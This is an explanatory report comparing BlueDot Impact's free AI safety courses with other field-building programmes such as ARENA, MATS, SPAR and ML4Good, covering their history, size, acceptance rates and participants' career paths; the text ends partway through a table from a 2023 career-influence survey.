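# BlueDot Impact and other AI safety training programmes

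## What does BlueDot offer, and what do the other programmes offer?

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. AI safety here means the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, and AI governance means the laws, institutions and company policies that bear on the same problem. BlueDot does field-building, which is work that increases the number and ability of people working on AI safety. People usually describe BlueDot as an early step towards more selective programmes, such as ARENA, a five-week technical course in London, and MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London.

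### BlueDot's history and size

BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. An online course followed, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do). In 2022 the team behind the course set up BlueDot Impact to work only on courses. By the time it announced the founding, the team had already started collating "downstream opportunities" for participants to pursue after the courses.

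An early round under the new name ran from February to April 2023. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes eight weeks of reading and small-group video discussion, then a four-week project, at around four hours a week, or nearly 50 hours over three months. The current starter course takes 25 hours and can be finished in five days, and the project is now a separate course.

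BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports that the first course had 400 participants in 2022, and that BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 by 2026. BlueDot also runs in-person programmes and makes grants. It has raised $71M and now has a team of 20, which it plans to expand to 50 within a year. It moved its headquarters from London to San Francisco in 2026.

Much of this growth is recent. An older BlueDot Impact summary reported 5,000 people trained and $35M raised, and *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, listed just seven BlueDot staff. The headline number needs a little care, since "trained" means that somebody took a course, and BlueDot's course pages give the total as 10,000 in some places and 12,000 in others.

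### The funnel

People in the field often picture training as a funnel leading to a job, with each stage taking fewer people and giving each of them more support. First, an introductory course explains the problem so that newcomers can decide whether it justifies a change of career. Next, a bootcamp, which is a short, full-time course, teaches technical skills. Then a research fellowship funds a period of research under a mentor, which gives the fellow research experience and usually something to show an employer.

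This sequence exists mostly in what the programmes tell their applicants, and nobody administers it. ML4Good (2026), which runs residential bootcamps, looks for people who have taken a first step into AI safety, and its leading example is a BlueDot or university course. MATS advises would-be applicants to build technical skills at ARENA or ML4Good and to get research experience through SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* lists eight programmes that the course should make someone a strong candidate for, including ARENA, SPAR and MATS. On the same page, BlueDot calls its courses "the main entry point into the AI safety field", which is a sales pitch, though ML4Good's advice is at least consistent with it.

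### Introductory courses

Most BlueDot participants begin with a course on where AI development is heading, what drives it and what could be done about the risks. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the course has five units, which participants take daily or weekly. Each unit consists of three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour Zoom discussion with about eight peers and a facilitator who knows the field. Courses like this, with a shared timetable and small groups led by a facilitator, are called cohort-based.

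Anyone can use BlueDot's readings for free without applying. Applicants are asking to join the discussion group and the community around it, and BlueDot rejects more than half of applications. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* explains why. BlueDot has rejected people from prestigious institutions who sent in three-word answers, and accepted people with modest titles who were already building things, writing, or applying for roles. It also wants a more specific plan than "apply for fellowships", which appears in dozens of applications every round.

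After AGI Strategy, BlueDot Impact expects people to specialise, and offers three further courses:

- Technical AI Safety takes 30 hours and covers the main research approaches, among them interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (limiting the damage a misbehaving model could do). Participants need to know roughly how developers train a language model, which a two-hour self-paced course will teach them.
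- Frontier AI Governance takes about 40 hours and has no formal prerequisite. BlueDot Impact's *Frontier AI Governance* distinguishes it from a fellowship in plain terms: it includes no full-time research placement.
- Biosecurity takes 30 hours and requires no biology.

There is also a 30-hour Project Sprint, in which people who can code produce a small piece of technical work with weekly mentoring. Complete beginners can start with a free 90-minute introduction.

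Student-run university groups offer similar courses in person, though the time their reading groups take varies a good deal. Purdue University's *AI Safety Purdue Hosting 8-week course, "Intro to AI Safety Seminar"* (2026) describes a seminar led by senior club members in spring 2026, with half an hour of reading and an hour of discussion a week. That adds up to 12 hours, about half as many as AGI Strategy. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, which shares its title with BlueDot's older courses, also runs for eight weeks and has no work outside the meetings. Harvard's group asks for two hours a week and provides lunch or dinner. Its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* has drawn over a hundred applicants a semester and accepted around half, so it is about as selective as BlueDot.

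Kairos, a field-building nonprofit, supports these groups by giving their student organisers money and mentoring through its Pathfinder fellowship. In autumn 2025, the fellowship had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, has run two main courses. The first was Introduction to ML Safety, which CAIS offered in autumn 2022. CAIS's *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program* describes it as an eight-week abridged version of ML Safety Scholars, a programme taught that summer, for students who already had a background in deep learning. CAIS later repeated the course as a virtual programme from June to August. It remains available for self-study, and the course directory *Self study* describes it as a PhD-level survey.

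CAIS aimed its other course at a much wider audience. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* announced it in 2024 together with a textbook by the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks. It planned nine weeks of small-group discussion and a four-week project, at five hours a week, with no technical background required. The first round had 240 participants, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). More rounds followed in spring and summer 2025. Edson's *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (2025) invited political scientists to another, scheduled for 3 November 2025 to 1 February 2026.

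By November 2026, the course's website, which is also the site for Hendrycks (2024), *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, was directing visitors to a free three-module course on Coursera, an abridged and updated version of the book. So CAIS still offers an introduction, but apparently one that people take by themselves. The discussion groups, the part most like BlueDot, seem to have stopped, at least for now.

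### Bootcamps

ML4Good's camps last eight days and take about 20 people each. Tuition, meals and accommodation are free, but participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it. The camps have two tracks, one for people with some technical background and one for people heading towards policy, operations, media or field-building. The organisers scheduled two camps of each kind for autumn 2026, in Britain and France.

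ARENA is longer and much harder to get into. Its seventh round, ARENA 7.0, ran from 5 January to 6 February 2026 at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety organisations. The first week is optional and covers the basics of neural networks. The second week covers transformers (the design behind today's language models) and how to interpret them. The third covers reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and the fourth covers evaluations, which measure what a model can do or tends to do. Participants spend the last week on a project and career planning. ARENA houses everyone in one block near the office.

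ARENA selected 34 of about 370 applicants, or roughly 9%, for 30 places. Applicants took a coding test and then had an interview. Nine of the 34 could not come, and four people from earlier rounds joined, so the final group had 29 participants. Seven of them held or were working towards doctorates, and another seven had at least a year's experience as software engineers. ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme" and looks for people who already have technical skill and some engagement with safety.

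In return, participants mainly learn faster. On average, they estimated that the content would have taken them 9.4 weeks to learn alone, compared with four weeks of teaching. They made this estimate on the last day of a course they rated 9.7 out of 10, so it may well be too high.

### Research programmes

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is another Kairos project. It matches mentees with experienced researchers for three months of remote, part-time work. Most projects take 5 to 20 hours a week. SPAR requires no previous research experience, although some mentors want specific skills. For autumn 2025 it expected to take just over 200 mentees but took 309, across 80 projects. By spring 2026 it offered more than 130 projects.

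The chance of getting into SPAR depends on how many projects a person applies to, because each mentor judges applications separately. SPAR reports that in autumn 2025, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that gap is probably because people who apply to more projects are keener.

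The process can also be a bit haphazard. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the pseudonymous applicant yeedrag (2025) recalled being rejected from every project, after which two mentors got in touch to ask what had happened. There had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag got a place after all. Around 18% of all applicants were accepted that round.

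MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students and is now among the best-known fellowships in the field. It says its purpose is to solve the "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. Its autumn 2026 cohort ran from 28 September to 4 December, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS selects about 4–7% of applicants. The strongest candidates have credible references and a record of research or of competence in the area they apply to. One applicant, yeedrag, spent 22 hours applying, 13 of them on applications to particular research streams, and did not get an offer. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and the rate for programmes like it at between 1% and 5%.

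### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Purpose | Length | Format | Cost to participant | Entry requirement | Cohort size | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, AGI Strategy | Introduce the problem | 25 hours over 5 days or 5 weeks | Online groups | Free | No set background; evidence of initiative | About 8 per group | Under 50% |
| BlueDot Impact, Technical AI Safety | Survey technical research | 30 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | Online groups | Free | Basics of how language models learn | About 8 per group | Not given |
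| BlueDot Impact, Frontier AI Governance | Survey policy questions | About 40 hours over 6 days or 6 weeks | Online groups | Free | None; some familiarity helps | Small groups | Not given |
| University groups | Introduce the problem | Typically 8 weeks, 1–2 hours a week | Mostly in person | No fee stated; meals at Harvard | Varies | Around 50 a semester at Harvard | About half at Harvard |
| Center for AI Safety, AI Safety, Ethics and Society (last known round ended February 2026) | Introduce the problem | 12–13 weeks, 5 hours a week | Online groups, then a project | Free | No technical background | 240 in the first round | Not given |
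| Center for AI Safety, Introduction to AI Safety | Introduce the problem | 3 modules | Self-paced, on Coursera | Free | None stated | No cohort | Open to all |
| ML4Good | Teach skills, prepare for a next step | 8 days | Residential | Free except travel | A first step, such as a BlueDot course | About 20 | Not given |
| ARENA | Teach technical skills | 4–5 weeks | In person, London | Accommodation provided | Programming skill, engagement with safety | 29 | About 9% |
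| SPAR | Give first research experience | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Remote, with a mentor | No fee stated | No research experience; varies by project | 309 in autumn 2025 | 13–33% |
| MATS | Train researchers | About 10 weeks | In person, with a mentor | Paid | Research record or relevant skill, two references | Not given | 4–7% |

The acceptance rates are hard to compare because the applicants are so different. Teachers, lawyers and community organisers apply to BlueDot, as well as engineers. ARENA advertises mainly through job boards and chat groups that people in AI safety already read, so its 9% acceptance rate is for a partly self-selected pool.

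Even allowing for that, SPAR takes about ten times as many people per round as ARENA and is easier to enter, although the standard picture puts it after ARENA because it offers research and ARENA offers teaching. Research programmes also seem to take more people than bootcamps across the field. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, another field-building organisation, that around 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026. ML4Good's four autumn camps have room for about 80, and a round of ARENA for 30. Unless other bootcamps are much larger than these two, most research fellows have never been to one. A person with decent programming skills could sensibly go straight from an introductory course to SPAR, and treat ARENA as an optional way of getting stronger.

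Governance has different fellowships for the later stages. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offers three months on a project outside traditional research. It suits people from communications, operations or programme management, as well as researchers who want to change direction. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy runs a three-month fellowship for people seeking policy roles. One round drew thousands of applications.

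## Do people go from BlueDot's courses to ARENA, MATS and other programmes?

Some do, and a few of them now run the programmes they moved on to. But ARENA, MATS, SPAR and ML4Good don't require a BlueDot course, and nobody seems to have published how many people make the move. The evidence is mostly advice to applicants and the careers of individual people.

### Requirements

MATS tells applicants that prior AI safety experience is "helpful but not required". ML4Good comes closest to asking applicants to have taken an introductory course, but it also accepts people who have attended events at a local university group or read a lot about the subject.

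BlueDot Impact's own *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* comes closest to having a BlueDot course as a prerequisite. It gives priority to people who have finished the Technical AI Safety course, but also considers applicants who can show they know the same material.

MATS once used BlueDot material in its own programme. In June 2023, the 69 people it had accepted for that summer began with a remote training phase, in which MATS asked them to complete Alignment 201, a course from BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals series. The scholars were meant to discuss the course in four sessions with a teaching assistant, but about a quarter attended none and only around 15% attended all four. Many mentors had set their own reading lists, and some told their scholars to treat Alignment 201 as a low priority.

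So even in 2023, the course was not a condition of getting into MATS, and many scholars skipped the discussions without losing their places. The practice seems to have ended, as the autumn 2026 programme has a main phase and an extension but no training phase.

### Recommendations

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, told a Japanese alignment group in a 2024 talk that MATS doesn't try to reach people who have never heard of the problem. It takes people who already understand it and equips them to do research, which leaves room for BlueDot. When the group asked what it should do in Japan, Kidd's suggestions included running BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course and ARENA in Japanese.

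MATS puts less weight on introductory courses in its written advice. It suggests SPAR, ARENA, ML4Good and PIBBSS, a fellowship aimed at people with doctorates. BlueDot appears further down the page, next to Arkose and AISafety.com, as the publisher of a useful list of resources. That is reasonable, since people planning to apply to MATS probably already know the basics.

Applicants hear much more about BlueDot when a programme rejects them. The forum post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, analyses rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, including MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and ML4Good. Almost half of the letters recommended BlueDot, far more than recommended any other organisation. The letters came from the post's author, some colleagues and organisations that agreed to share theirs, so the exact proportion doesn't mean much, but recommending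 BlueDot is clearly common. This also means that people can apply for a fellowship first and take an introductory course only after being rejected.

The author isn't sure how useful this advice is. Most people who apply for selective fellowships have heard of BlueDot, and those who have already taken all its courses can feel "stuck at the starting gate" when a programme recommends one in its rejection letter. ML4Good handles this better than most. It has seven rejection letters for different kinds of applicant, and in the one for overqualified people it encourages them to apply as teachers.

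A referral is usually just a line in an email for now, but programmes could pass good applicants directly to each other. The same post suggests this for people who only just missed a place, though it says organisations probably wouldn't trust each other's judgement enough to accept them. It also says that somebody is building a shared database of applicants, which isn't public yet.

BlueDot's staff look out for promising people during the Technical AI Safety course and introduce them to the people who run fellowships. BlueDot also reports that its alumni have gone on to all eight of the programmes it recommends. It doesn't give numbers, so there may have been only one person in each.

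BlueDot has also helped the Pivotal fellowship find applicants. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal* advertised a 2026 Zoom session with Tilman Räuker, Pivotal's co-director, on what strong applicants and research proposals look like. BlueDot timed the session so that people could hear from Pivotal before applications closed on 3 May.

### Paths that people have taken

Kidd's own career is the best-known example of the route. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds both BlueDot and MATS, includes it in a collection of career stories. Kidd was a physics PhD student at the University of Queensland and helped organise the effective altruism group there. He became interested in AI risk through climate activism and nuclear winter. He completed the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, then applied to two research institutes and got into neither.

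After that he joined the MATS pilot, which had five scholars. During the research phase he sent one of the organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to help run it. He has led MATS with Christian Smith since late 2022.

The course was one of several steps for Kidd. He also went to a workshop on AI risk in Berkeley, where he met many of his future colleagues, and it would be hard to separate the effects of the two. Many more people now try this route, and about 2,200 applied to MATS for summer 2026. Asya asked people whose work already seemed valuable how they had got there, so the collection leaves out anyone who took the course and went back to their old job.

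Another of Asya's stories is about Adam, who joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard's student group. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research. Adam applied to MATS, spent the fellowship at Redwood, and has worked there since. His course had the same name as BlueDot's, but students at his university ran it, so he could reasonably answer either yes or no if a survey asked whether he had come through BlueDot.

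Rich, a research manager at MATS in London, is a more recent example of someone who followed the standard sequence almost exactly. He left a physics PhD in early 2018 after finding out about AI safety, and became a software engineer to build up his skills. He took AI Safety Fundamentals in 2024 and went to an ML4Good camp in 2025. He then became a MATS scholar, working on ways to monitor AI systems from the outside, and afterwards joined the staff. He went from the course to the job in about two years, but he had already been a software engineer for years before taking the course.

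Of the roughly 70 staff biographies that MATS publishes, eight mention taking a BlueDot or AI Safety Fundamentals course, and two more mention teaching for BlueDot. The number of staff who took a course must be higher than eight, because Kidd took one and his biography doesn't mention it.

More surprisingly, Rich is the only one of the eight whose biography also mentions being a MATS scholar. Skylar spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners, a baseball team, then took courses with BlueDot and AI Safety Camp (a part-time research programme) and changed career in 2025. Robyn designed AI evaluations at a large research contractor, then came to the field through BlueDot's Technical AI Safety course. Both are now research managers, who help MATS fellows with their research. For people with this much experience, an introductory course can apparently be enough preparation for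 a job at a fellowship, without doing the fellowship first.

### The shared office in London

Staff and participants from several programmes have also met through LISA, the London office where ARENA runs. ARENA (2025) listed BlueDot among the organisations based there, along with the research programmes Pivotal and LASR Labs, when it invited applications for its early 2026 round. MATS scholars have also worked there, and MATS says LISA hosted regular Thursday talks in 2024 by organisations including BlueDot.

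The 26 participants in ARENA's May–June 2026 round gave the LISA office an average rating of 9.4 out of 10, and several told ARENA that they had learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners. Two participants were being considered for jobs as a direct result of being there. Most BlueDot participants take their courses on Zoom, so they don't get these benefits. The office probably did more to help the people running the programmes get to know each other than it did for BlueDot participants.

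It isn't clear that BlueDot still works at LISA now that its headquarters are in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists a San Francisco campus as the location of its new eight-week fellowship. However, Connor Campbell, who chairs BlueDot's board, also sits on LISA's board with Kidd, who co-founded LISA.

### How many people make the move?

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the best data on moves between programmes, but it doesn't cover BlueDot. It draws on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had been on one of nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal and GovAI. Only 12.4% of them had done another AI safety fellowship first. Among MATS fellows, the figure was 15.1% (33 of 218).

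Clay also counted people who had gone directly between one programme and another, in either direction:

| Programmes | People |
|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 |

Going by their profiles, at most about 3% of these MATS fellows had come straight from ARENA. The true share is probably higher because, as Clay points out, people often leave less selective programmes off their profiles. But even if it were three times as high, around nine in ten MATS fellows would have arrived some other way.

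Some people also take the stages in a different order. In ARENA's May–June 2026 round, eight of the 26 participants came from AI safety work or fellowships, a group that includes people who had just finished another programme. Six participants had offers of full-time AI safety jobs before the course began and were using ARENA to get better at that work.

ARENA groups its participants by occupation and education, so its figures don't show who had taken a BlueDot course. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't give a separate figure for fellowships.

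MATS almost collected the missing number. It asked applicants for summer 2026 which courses and research programmes they had done, but a bug in the application form swapped the follow-up questions. Applicants who ticked "research program" got the questions about courses, and those who ticked "structured course" got the ones about research programmes. The answers are therefore unreliable except for people who ticked both.

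The rest of the form still worked, and MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the applications, used it to test whether past involvement in AI safety predicted success. Applicants counted as successful if at least one research stream put them on its ranked list. The number of kinds of involvement they had ticked barely predicted this. If you took one ranked and one unranked applicant at random and guessed that the one with more kinds of involvement was ranked, you would be right about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

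This doesn't show that courses are useless, because the count gives about the same weight to a weekend of reading groups as to a year of serious study. Another question, which asked applicants to rank the risks from AI, was a considerably better predictor. MATS scored the answers against a reference ranking, and 3.8% of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth made it onto a stream's list, compared with 15.1% in the top fifth. Nobody has tested whether BlueDot's courses improve people's answers to this question, but they teach this kind of material. If they do improve the answers, what people learn on a course might help them even though having it on their CV does not.

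References may matter as well. In its wider review of selection, MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was a stronger signal than any other type of reference. A SPAR mentor who has supervised someone for three months can more easily write a detailed reference than a BlueDot facilitator who has spent ten hours with them in group calls. This may be one reason why MATS sends would-be applicants to SPAR.

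The share of MATS fellows who had taken a BlueDot course would show how much MATS draws on BlueDot, but the share of BlueDot graduates who go on to MATS matters more to someone deciding whether to take a course. These shares could be very different. MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026, while BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people. Even if everyone who received an offer had taken a BlueDot course, they would be only about 1% of its graduates. Research fellowships as a whole have room for many more people.

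Neither number would show that taking a BlueDot course had helped anyone get in. MATS would also need to know what share of rejected applicants had taken one. If 40% of fellows and 40% of rejected applicants had done so, the course would probably make little difference to selection, though it might still have persuaded some of them to apply. MATS could compare the two shares in its next round of applications if it fixed the form.

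## Where does BlueDot offer the same things as other programmes?

BlueDot has always overlapped with university groups and the Center for AI Safety, which also teach introductory courses. Since 2025 it has moved into later stages too, so it now overlaps with some of the fellowships and incubators it recommends to its graduates.

### One reading list, many teachers

BlueDot publishes its readings, so a student group can run a course without writing one. Student groups have used AI Safety Fundamentals this way for years. Adam took the course through Harvard's group, and Ryan Kidd recommended the same approach to the group in Japan.

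Kairos supports many of these student groups. It had three staff in January 2026, and its strategy was to build programmes that cost little for each extra participant. Student groups fit that strategy well because the organisers are already on campus and somebody else has chosen the readings.

Courses with the same title can still differ. MIT's group also calls its course AI Safety Fundamentals but sets no work outside the meetings. Its students must be covering the subject in much less depth than BlueDot's, although they also get to know people nearby who care about it. BlueDot has replaced its older courses, so a group still using a reading list it copied from BlueDot a few years ago would now be teaching a rather different course.

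### BlueDot's syllabus and the Center for AI Safety's

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that was much better at reasoning than its predecessors. BlueDot Impact decided that its courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming, interviewed more than 50 experts, and planned a new set around "defence in depth". The idea is to have several independent layers of protection, so that when one fails another may still hold. BlueDot's plan had five:

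- preventing people from training dangerous models
- detecting dangerous capabilities
- constraining what a dangerous model can do
- withstanding the attacks that get through
- adapting society to advanced AI

BlueDot compared the layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Dan Hendrycks's textbook for the Center for AI Safety, which also covers complex systems, machine ethics and collective action problems, uses the same comparison in its chapter on safety engineering. Hendrycks presents it among general theories of how things go wrong. BlueDot used it to work out which jobs need doing, and matched each layer to occupations, such as treaty negotiators for prevention and cybersecurity specialists for withstanding attacks.

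The Center for AI Safety's most technical course, Introduction to ML Safety, goes deeper than BlueDot's Technical AI Safety. It assumes more background knowledge and covers research problems such as making models robust to unusual inputs. According to one participant's outline, BlueDot's 2025 course covers topics closer to what AI companies do now: filtering training data, training models on human feedback or written principles, testing for dangerous capabilities, and deceptive behaviour. The ML Safety course dates from 2022, so someone who wants to understand current models would probably do better with BlueDot's.

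BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety used to teach in similar ways, but BlueDot has kept its discussion groups and the Center seems to have dropped them. The Center's textbook has the advantage of being one connected explanation by one author, and anyone can read it, whether or not BlueDot accepts them. There is little reason to choose between the book and the BlueDot course, since a person could read the book while waiting for a round to begin.

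### The move into later stages

When BlueDot Impact announced its founding, it planned to help people into high-impact careers by running good courses. Its 2025 plan was to hire a specialist for each subject who would find out what was holding the field back, recruit people who could fix it, train them, and place them in jobs, which together make up most of the funnel.

BlueDot carried out only part of the plan. Its current courses don't include the Defensive Engineering course it proposed for people who build resilient infrastructure. But it still aims to recruit and place people, and it now has staff for "talent investing", separate from those who run its courses, programmes and grants.

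The Deep Field Fellowship is the clearest example of the change. It lasts eight weeks, full-time and in person in San Francisco, and BlueDot pays for flights, housing and food. The next round runs from 1 February to 26 March 2027. It is for people who have already decided to work on AI full-time but are new to the field, or know only one part of it. BlueDot promises them "years of AI safety context". It had already tried something similar on a small scale with Context Week, a four-day experiment in helping people understand the field and decide how to contribute, and published an account of it in September 2026.

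The Deep Field Fellowship lasts about as long as MATS, but seems to be more about understanding the whole field than producing research. Its nearest counterpart is probably the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley that Kairos runs with Constellation. The residency is for early-career generalists, meaning people who run projects, teams or events rather than do research. The organisers of a panel called *AI Safety Needs Generalists* said such people need help because there is no clear route in and "referrals and ecosystem fluency do most of the work". The Deep Field Fellowship should help participants get referrals and learn their way around the field, since they spend eight weeks in San Francisco.

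The AI Security Bootcamp teaches technical people practical security skills in person. BlueDot lists it among its own programmes but links to a separate website, so another organisation may well run it. ARENA has a similar format but prepares people for safety research, so the two probably compete for some of the same engineers while training them for different jobs.

### Programmes for founders

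Incubator Week grew out of the AGI Strategy course. BlueDot Impact launched the course alongside a $1M fund, and within two months it had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1M for earlier companies. BlueDot invited a handful of them to "incubator weeks", where they worked on ideas for AI safety companies. Its early grants totalled $130,000 and went towards a tool for pricing AI insurance and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

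BlueDot said at the time that, unlike other AI safety incubators, it studied a problem in depth before recruiting anyone to work on it, and looked for people who had founded companies rather than junior talent. The first problem it studied was stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. After three weeks and more than 50 interviews, it knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time.

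The current version of Incubator Week is less distinctive. It lasts five days and is open to people working in or near AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity who have a friend or colleague they might start something with. They don't need to have started a company before.

MATS has a Founding and Field-Building track for much the same people. It says that organisations are increasingly short of managers and that there are more promising ideas than people to lead them. In its July 2026 job advert, *Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, GovAI makes almost the same case for paying people to spend a year starting something new.

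| Programme | Length | Who it suits | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, Incubator Week | 5 days | People in or near the field with a possible co-founder | Expenses, and up to $200,000 in funding |
| MATS, Founding and Field-Building | 10–12 weeks, with a possible 6–12 month extension | Founders, field-builders and general managers | Paid fellowship |
| GovAI, Entrepreneur-in-Residence | 1 year | People starting an organisation or project in AI governance and safety | Salary, and $150,000 in seed funding |

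Two friends might find out in a week at BlueDot that they work well together, then spend a year at GovAI building something. BlueDot had also planned a longer programme of its own. Its job advert *Head of Operations*, published before the move to San Francisco, described an entrepreneurs-in-residence programme that would host 10 to 20 founders at a time, but BlueDot doesn't list one among its current programmes.

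The organisations also help each other. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, is a mentor in the MATS track. According to MATS's *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, fellows spend the first week or two choosing a project and the rest of the time carrying it out. They can plan a company or launch a field-building project. Erwan's suggestions for field-building include persuading maths olympiad winners or elite military units to work on AI safety, so a MATS fellow could spend the programme recruiting people into the field, which is BlueDot's main business. Erwan offers at least two half-hour meetings a week, or daily collaboration for fellows who want to work from BlueDot's office.

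BlueDot has promoted at least one other incubator. It hosted *Inside Seldon Lab*, an event where founders could learn about Seldon, which backs AI security companies, and decide whether to apply for its second batch.

### Sprints and grants

BlueDot's Project Sprint resembles the weekend hackathons run by Apart Research, a nonprofit that studies manipulation by AI. According to Apart Research's *About*, more than 8,700 people have taken part in the hackathons and submitted over 1,700 projects. That is close to the 10,000 people who have taken BlueDot's courses, so if BlueDot is the main entry point into the field, Apart must be a close rival. Apart's figure may count some people more than once, though.

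Apart's sprints are open to anyone, while BlueDot's sprint is only for people who can code. BlueDot's is also longer and comes with a mentor, which allows somewhat more careful work. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists projects by title, including a replication of a study on whether language models will try to persuade people of harmful things, and a tool that uses a language model to block malicious commands before a computer runs them. A weekend with Apart is a quicker way for someone to find out whether they like research. SPAR's three months are better for someone who wants a reference from a mentor.

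Some of BlueDot's grants pay for these projects. They seem to be a small part of the total, because by spring 2026 BlueDot had given out only $50,000 in rapid grants and hoped to triple that. BlueDot says it has awarded $12.6M altogether to people changing careers or starting projects. The closest counterpart is probably the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that has made many small grants to individuals. BlueDot's staff may have watched an applicant work for several weeks, which is an advantage over an ordinary funder, but BlueDot might also favour people it already knows.

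### BlueDot's reasons

BlueDot thinks the field is growing far too slowly, and has said that AI safety needs 100,000 people by 2030. In an October 2026 podcast, excerpted by the newsletter directory Reletter, Erwan estimated that two or three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well, and said that growth of 30% to 40% a year was not enough. At 40% a year, 3,000 people would become about 11,500 in four years.

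Existing programmes can't close a gap of that size, which is probably why BlueDot has begun to talk less about jobs and more about problems. In September 2026, BlueDot Impact published Erwan's *What we're building at BlueDot*, subtitled "The most important problems still need owners". BlueDot's strategy is to find capable people to take charge of those problems. In November, Li-Lian Ang, who leads the courses team, followed with *Don't just get a job, solve the problem*. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* summarises the advice as picking a problem first, rather than choosing what to work on based on current vacancies.

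This advice helps explain the grants and Incubator Week. If nobody is responsible for a problem, there may be no employer to apply to, so somebody has to pay the first person who takes it on. The advice is harder to follow for newcomers who don't yet know which problems matter, and the Deep Field Fellowship is presumably meant for them.

### Is the overlap a good thing?

The overlap is mostly good for applicants. Programmes as selective as MATS are bound to turn away some good people, and a second programme gives them another chance. Fellowships could also now suggest the Deep Field Fellowship or a grant in their rejection letters, instead of a course the applicant may already have taken.

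An additional programme can also shorten the wait for applicants, especially if it recruits at a different time of year from the others. Larkin (2026) notes in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that programmes usually recruit only once or twice a year, with short application windows, and that many winter rounds had already closed by October.

Larkin's list also includes two new programmes for people who are not an obvious fit for a general introductory course. Both came out of the Generator Residency. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the other is an intensive course in Washington for technical people moving into policy.

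Duplication mainly hurts the field as a whole, because every programme needs its own staff. If BlueDot hired only from within the field, the 30 people it plans to add would be about 1% of Erwan's estimate of two or three thousand. Some of those hires could otherwise be doing research. Chris Strahle, a doctor who works on biosecurity at BlueDot, thinks more researchers should switch to talent work, and wrote a post for BlueDot Impact in October 2026 called *If you are awesome at technical work, do talent*. Switching helps the field if each person who does it brings in several others as capable as themselves, most of whom no other programme would have found.

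BlueDot and the MATS founding track already duplicate some recruitment work. BlueDot looks for promising people and introduces them to employers. In the MATS founding track, the investor and grantmaker Halcyon wants fellows to go through thousands of people in its database and match them with organisations it supports, and another mentor offers headhunting projects. Duplication also makes more work for applicants, since each programme has its own application form, and some take many hours to complete.

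The overlap is therefore easiest to defend where good applicants outnumber places, as they appear to in research fellowships. It is harder to defend in programmes for founders, because MATS and GovAI both say that money is plentiful but people to lead new projects are scarce. If so, another incubator may just compete for the same few people. BlueDot's original plan to recruit experienced founders from outside the field was a better way to address that shortage than asking people already in the field to bring a friend.

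## How do funders and participants compare BlueDot with other programmes?

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) funds BlueDot, MATS, ARENA and many university groups. Its publications favour university groups and in-person events over online courses, but the main evidence is a 2023 survey. The programmes also publish their own results, but their methods differ too much for a fair ranking.

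### The 2023 survey

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Asya published the answers in 2026:

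| Influence | People who named it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGISF online course | 5 | 2% |

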